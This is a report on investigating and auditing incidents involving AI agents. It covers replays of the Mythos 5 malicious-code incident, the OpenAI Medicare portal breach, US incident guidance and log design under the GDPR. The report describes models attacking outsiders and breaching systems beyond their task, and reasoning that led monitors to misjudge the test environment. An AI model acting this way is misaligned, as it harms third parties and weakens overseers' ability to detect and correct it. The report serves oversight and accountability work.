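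The attack occurred in 3 of the 25 replays (12%), but with so few replays the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 31%. Even if none of the 25 had ended in an attack, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 11%. The result is also more favourable than the researchers' reading suggests, because the explicit instruction prevented the attack in 22 of 25 replays, while facts about the victim had prevented none.

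Anthropic found much the same in the PyPI incident. At one point in the session, stronger evidence that the internet was real led Mythos 5 to acknowledge this possibility in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without that evidence. Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and it became much less likely to continue when given clues that the attack was unauthorised. Replays can therefore distinguish two failures that look similar in a log.

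The timing of an instruction also mattered. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when it had read the reminder three turns earlier. An auditor who finds the €300 rule in the agency's session therefore can't assume that the rule still had much influence when the agent placed the order.

The summaries belong in the audit record along with the original messages and tool calls, because after each summary the agent works from a new text. In the PyPI session, Mythos 5 had almost stopped acknowledging real-world effects when questioned, but after the second summary it acknowledged them in about 40% of answers.

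Replays have serious limits. The simulated replies may be unrealistic, and a model that notices this may act differently. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the incident for this reason. The saved session may already contain misconduct, which could make the model more likely to misbehave again. Investigators also need access to the same model, which an outside auditor may not get.

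To find out whether the behaviour was limited to one session, AISI also tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Opus 4.8 in 8%. The newer Claude models rarely or never did. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains this. Their disagreement seems fairly small. Anthropic has some evidence that additional alignment training reduces biased reasoning, while Järviniemi and colleagues say only that they can't rule out awareness, since the newer models suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in 2% of runs.

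The two organisations agree on the main points, but they studied the same transcripts and discussed their findings with each other. METR's separate review of the transcripts will be a better test of their conclusions.

### A breach that the Australian government learned of three months later

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

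A delay like this can arise because the company discovered the breach promptly and said nothing, or because it did not look at its records until much later. A duty to notify would address the first problem, while the second calls for better monitoring, so an incident report should give the date of discovery as well as the date of the event. Anthropic's July report gives both, so outsiders can see that the company took about three months to find its earliest cases but only three days to notify the organisations affected.

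Late notice also damages the evidence. A portal's operator may routinely delete its access logs, so after three months there may be nothing left to compare with the developer's account of which data the agent saw.

### The American practices for incidents

In October, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance for such cases. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They call these systems "super intelligence", the term the US government now prefers.

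The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise human oversight or the limits of its task. The limits can be implicit, which matters because AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone. The examples include unauthorised financial transactions, so the business-class ticket might qualify if €2,140 counts as significant. It wouldn't qualify if hidden text on a fare page had caused the purchase, because the agencies treat actions caused by such an attack as instructed. An operator would therefore need a record of what the agent had read just to classify the event.

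Practice 4 is to validate and secure monitors, and Anthropic's tests show why this is necessary. When the company ran its current monitors on the old incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But monitors that review transcripts afterwards, including the model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor given only the tool calls and results would not be exposed to that reasoning, but it would also miss any admissions in it.

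Federal agencies advise companies to test their controls with people as well as AI systems, and to work with independent auditors. But according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models in tests, because there is too much data for people to read.

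Practice 5 covers collecting, retaining and analysing evidence. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. NIST, NSA and CISA also want companies to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents. Such a channel would have been useful to the GitHub maintainer, who could see that the code was suspicious but had no obvious way to find out whose agent had sent it. However, outsiders still need to identify the operator before they can use its channel.

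NIST has also published *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (IR 8621, 2026), a report on a workshop it held on 14 May with more than 400 participants. The report lists the work that remains. NIST plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and to explore new resources for model developers. Other work concerns monitoring and collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and dividing responsibilities between developers, operators and users. When the participants met, the January break-in and at least one of the later three had happened, but nobody had found them.

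### Failures to look, keep and tell

Some of the gaps were technical. Investigators had no reliable way to establish what a model had understood, and replays showed only what it tended to do. Mythos 5's reasoning would have persuaded some monitors, and some logs could not link one agent's messages to another agent's use of them.

The longest delays in the tests occurred because nobody read the transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring or a more thorough review of transcripts and network logs could have exposed the problem sooner. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, considers inadequate monitoring the common failure in the summer's incidents. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

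Record-keeping went better. Anthropic still had the January transcript in August, more than six months later. A policy that matched the EU AI Act's six-month minimum would have allowed the company to delete it before anyone knew it mattered. The Medicare case is the clearest failure to notify, at least from the Australian government's perspective, regardless of when OpenAI found out.

None of these investigations depended on whether an operator had forged its logs, so hashes and signatures would not have revealed the break-ins any earlier. This is only weak evidence that hashes and signatures are unnecessary, because the detailed accounts come from organisations that searched their own records and chose to publish what they found. A company that had altered its logs would be unlikely to do either.

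## Who should keep the records, and who may read them?

The investigators of the 2026 incidents mostly searched records their own organisations had made and kept. In a dispute over money, the other side has little reason to accept records kept that way. If the booking agency runs the agent, writes the log, stores it and chooses the auditor, the user has to trust the agency at every step.

### Separating the agent, the recorder and the auditor

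Kühlewind and Birkholz divide the work among several roles. The table shows what could go wrong if the agency held all of them.

| Role | Job | What the agency could do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Carries out the task | Order a ticket the user didn't want |
| Recorder | Turns prompts, tool calls and hand-overs into signed records | Leave out the €300 rule before signing |
| Store | Keeps the records and supplies them to auditors | Delete or withhold the order |
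| Transparency log | Issues receipts for registered records | Backdate an approval, or show different people different histories |
| Auditor | Compares the records with the user's intent and the permissions in force | Clear its own agent |

One company may hold several of these roles. Kühlewind and Birkholz want the recorder to be independent and to sign with its own key, because if an agent records itself, its operator can later deny the evidence it gives outsiders. But they also let the software that hosts an agent do the recording, which is easier to set up. They acknowledge that this makes collusion possible, and suggest an independent recorder or registration in a transparency log as remedies.

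Registering records in a transparency log is the much weaker remedy, because the log preserves a false record just as it does a true one. An independent recorder is better only if it receives the customer's message before the agency can change it, for instance because another company runs the gateway where messages arrive. In the flight example, the user's agent and the airline already do part of this, since each records its own side of the exchange. Running the transparency log is the easiest role to give to an outsider, because the log can work without access to the content.

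Kühlewind and Birkholz allow a separate organisation to run the auditor but don't require it. They leave the rules for searching the store to a future specification, so their draft doesn't settle who counts as an authorised auditor.

### What the records reveal

Every additional company that helps keep the records might read or leak them. Suppose the user had asked for a cheap flight to see a cancer specialist. The prompt would contain health information, and even if the user had named only a clinic, the model's reasoning might contain it. Birkholz and colleagues warn that reasoning entries can contain inferences about a user's health or political opinions, and that tool calls may contain passwords and API keys. The records could also expose the agency's secrets, such as the commission it earns from each airline.

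The identifiers that let an auditor connect a request with a purchase also let companies connect a user's activities. If an agent identifies its user as `user-7` to an airline, a pharmacy and a bank, those three could combine their records into one profile. The audit context also shows the airline that its sale belongs to a larger task, roughly how large that task is, and who took part earlier. Even a signature can serve as an identifier, because two companies that receive the same signed record can match it.

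### Hashes, encryption, separate identifiers and redaction

Kühlewind and Birkholz want companies to be able to register only a hash and keep the content in a store they control. A plain hash protects a short record badly, however. Suppose someone knows the layout and identifiers of the ticket record, as another company in the chain might, but not the fare class (four options), the price (up to €5,000 in whole euros) or whether the ticket is cancellable. That leaves 4 × 5,000 × 2 = 40,000 possible records, and a laptop can hash them all in under a second and see which one matches. The usual defence is to add a long random number, called a salt, and keep it secret:

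$$c = H(s,\ \text{record})$$

Without the salt $s$, nobody can test a guess against $c$. The entry still shows that the agency registered something at 10:04, so a rival could count its orders. To prevent this, the agency could register one combined hash for an hour's records, but it would then have up to an hour to alter them before registering the hash.

A company can also encrypt the content, or the identifiers that link records, so that only a named auditor can read them. This suits a regulator with a permanent role. It works less well for the flight, because nobody knew on 28 May which auditor the user would choose in June. The agency could re-encrypt the records for the new auditor, but the user would then depend on the agency's cooperation. Birkholz and colleagues point to a similar problem when a model's provider encrypts the model's reasoning, because auditors can then read it only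 if the provider helps.

Separate identifiers make it harder to follow a user from one service to another. The user could be `p-19` to the airline and `q-52` to the pharmacy. Kühlewind and Birkholz also suggest that a company could replace the whole delegation chain with a meaningless code before passing it on, and keep the key in its own store. If the agency did this, the airline would no longer learn who had taken part earlier, but the auditor would need the agency to explain the code, and the agency might lie. Registering a salted hash of the explanation at the time of the order would prevent the agency from changing the explanation later. The airline needs the passenger's real name anyway, so separate identifiers protect the user better from services that don't need it, such as a fare-comparison tool.

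Redaction removes sensitive parts altogether. Birkholz and colleagues recommend letting operators configure redaction rules for common patterns, such as card numbers, and choose to record only certain types of entry. An agency that chose not to record messages would protect its customers' privacy but lose its record of the €300 rule. Redacting a record after signing breaks the signature, and if the record is redacted before signing, the auditor can't check what was there. A format can avoid both problems by hashing each field with its own salt and signing the list of hashes. The agency could then show an auditor the price rule and withhold the reason for the trip, and the signature would still be valid.

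Somebody also has to monitor who reads the records. Birkholz and colleagues want a log of who read which records, when, and on what legal basis. They note that this log may itself contain personal data.

### The right to erasure and a log that nobody can edit

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company to erase their personal data. The company can refuse while it needs the data to meet a legal duty or deal with a legal claim, so the agency could keep its records during the dispute over the ticket. Once neither reason applies, the agency has to erase them, but an append-only log is designed to prevent erasure.

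The closest official guidance is *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), adopted in final form in July by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The guidelines cover blockchains, which are append-only logs that many computers share. They apply to a transparency log only by analogy, and parts of them exclude blockchains that a single organisation runs for itself. The EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse, and it warns that a company which didn't plan for deletion may have to delete the whole chain. Deleting a transparency log that many companies share would destroy the other companies' evidence too.

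The EDPB's preferred solution is to keep personal data outside the chain and put only a proof of its existence on it. For the flight, this would work as follows:

1. On 28 May, the agency registers the salted hash $c$ and keeps the record and the salt in its own store.
2. During the dispute, it gives both to the auditor, who recomputes $c$ and finds it in the log.
3. When the agency no longer has a reason to keep the record, it deletes the record and the salt. The hash stays in the log.

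Whether this counts as erasure depends on what survives.

| What survives besides the hash | Can anyone link the hash to the user? | Can anyone prove what the record contained? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but the hash had no salt | Yes, by guessing a short record | Yes, after a correct guess |
| The salt | Yes, whoever has the salt can test guesses | Yes, after a correct guess |
| The airline's copy of the record and the salt | Yes, the airline can | Yes |
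| Nothing, and the hash had a salt | Not in practice | No |

The EDPB treats even a salted hash as personal data while the salt exists. It says that once the salt is deleted, the hash should no longer be linkable to the original data, unless someone has broken the hash function or leaked the salt.

The log has to be designed for this. In the simple hash chain described earlier, each link is computed from the full record, so an auditor can't recheck the chain after a deletion. If each link uses the salted hash instead, the auditor can:

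$$h_i = H(c_i,\ h_{i-1})$$

Deletion always removes evidence. The EDPB acknowledges that an anonymised entry loses its meaning and remains only so that people can verify the other entries. Birkholz and colleagues suggest deleting personal data after the legally required period and keeping cryptographic commitments that still allow verification. However, a commitment can verify only content that someone still has. The remaining hash shows that a record once existed, whereas an ordinary deletion may leave no trace. An agency at fault might use privacy as a pretext for destroying evidence. Requiring a dated entry with a reason for every deletion would make this easier to detect.

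Deleting the content and the salt therefore resolves most of the conflict for the body of a record, but not for identifiers stored openly beside the hash. The EDPB applies retention limits to these identifiers too, including public keys that can identify a person. If the user had signed the delegation with a personal key, as South and colleagues propose, and the log displayed that key, the entry would still point to the user after the content was deleted.

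The guidelines are also somewhat inconsistent about hashes. In one passage the EDPB recommends keyed hashes or commitments for data that has to be on the chain, and in another it advises against registering hashed personal data there. A perfectly hiding commitment is the safest choice under both passages. It works like a salted hash, except that it fits every possible record equally well, so even unlimited computing power can't reveal the original once the random value is gone. But no commitment can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding, so someone with enough computing power could make this kind match a different record, which would weaken it as evidence.

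Whether the log's operator has duties under the GDPR may depend on its independence. Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. An independent operator that receives only salted hashes might have no realistic way to identify anyone. But if it runs the log on the agency's behalf, the agency's ability to identify the user counts, and the operator must also treat the hashes as personal data. Consultation on the draft ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

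In the consultation on the EDPB's blockchain guidelines, Caglayan Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani objected that the EDPB had overlooked that nobody can alter a blockchain. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* reports that the final version changed very little. The objection has some merit for public blockchains that already contain personal data, but it is much weaker for agents' audit logs, because companies can still design those to hold only salted hashes or commitments.

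### Certification schemes for agents

Companies that sell agents can already hire outside auditors through certification schemes. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched one specifically for agents, AIUC-1, in 2025. It includes more than 50 controls, an annual audit and quarterly technical tests. The audit firm Schellman was the first accredited auditor, and AIUC itself runs the technical tests and issues the certificate.

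The scheme requires logs, but they don't have to be good enough to convince an opponent. myctrl.tools' *Log model activity* reproduces the logging control as it stood in April 2026. Companies must log the system's activity, such as its inputs, processing steps and outputs, and store the logs with suitable retention periods and access controls. Protection against tampering, including ways to detect gaps and reordering, is only supplemental, so the booking agency could probably meet this control with a log it was free to rewrite. The control doesn't mention delegation or the authority behind an action. The typical evidence is a screenshot of the logging code or settings, which can show that logging was on when it was taken but not that the log for 28 May is complete.

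Draft requirements from HITRUST, another certification body, are more specific about what the records should contain. They call for the time of each input, the user account behind the request, where the request came from, the exact output and the version of the model. In the flight example, the account might belong to the user's agent, so even these fields might not identify the user.

Descriptions of AIUC-1 auditors' access vary. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, says the auditor has to review production code, configuration and logs. BSI, the British standards body, says in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that its part is to assess governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Both are advertising a service. A review of production logs could range from reading a few sample entries to searching real customers' sessions.

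The auditor's independence is a more serious concern. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the rules, runs the tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells insurance that depends on certification. The company seeking certification chooses which agent to submit and which auditor to use, and audit firms compete for its repeat business. Zeltser compares the scheme to credit ratings, where rated companies pay the agencies, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The scheme has at least one safeguard, according to a consultancy's listing on AWS, which says an auditor may not also help the client prepare.

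AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hit their own insurance business. That is a good reason to test whether agents are safe, but a weaker reason to demand good logs. If the insurance covers claims against the agency and customers have to prove fault, a missing record can save the insurer money.

Certification of AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001 separates these functions better, because outside bodies accredit the certifiers. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* lists rules on the certifiers' impartiality, conflicts of interest and financing. But a certification audit may never examine the agent that bought the ticket.

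### What the user can demand to see

None of these auditors works for the user, and a certificate wouldn't settle the dispute over the flight. The user can also seek evidence under the GDPR, which lets people ask any company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The company must normally reply within a month. The user could ask both the agency and the airline and compare their answers. The agency's copy should include the request it received, with the €300 rule if the agency recorded it. But the agency may withhold parts that would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, and the GDPR doesn't expressly require it to supply the signature, receipt or salt that the user would need to check the copy.
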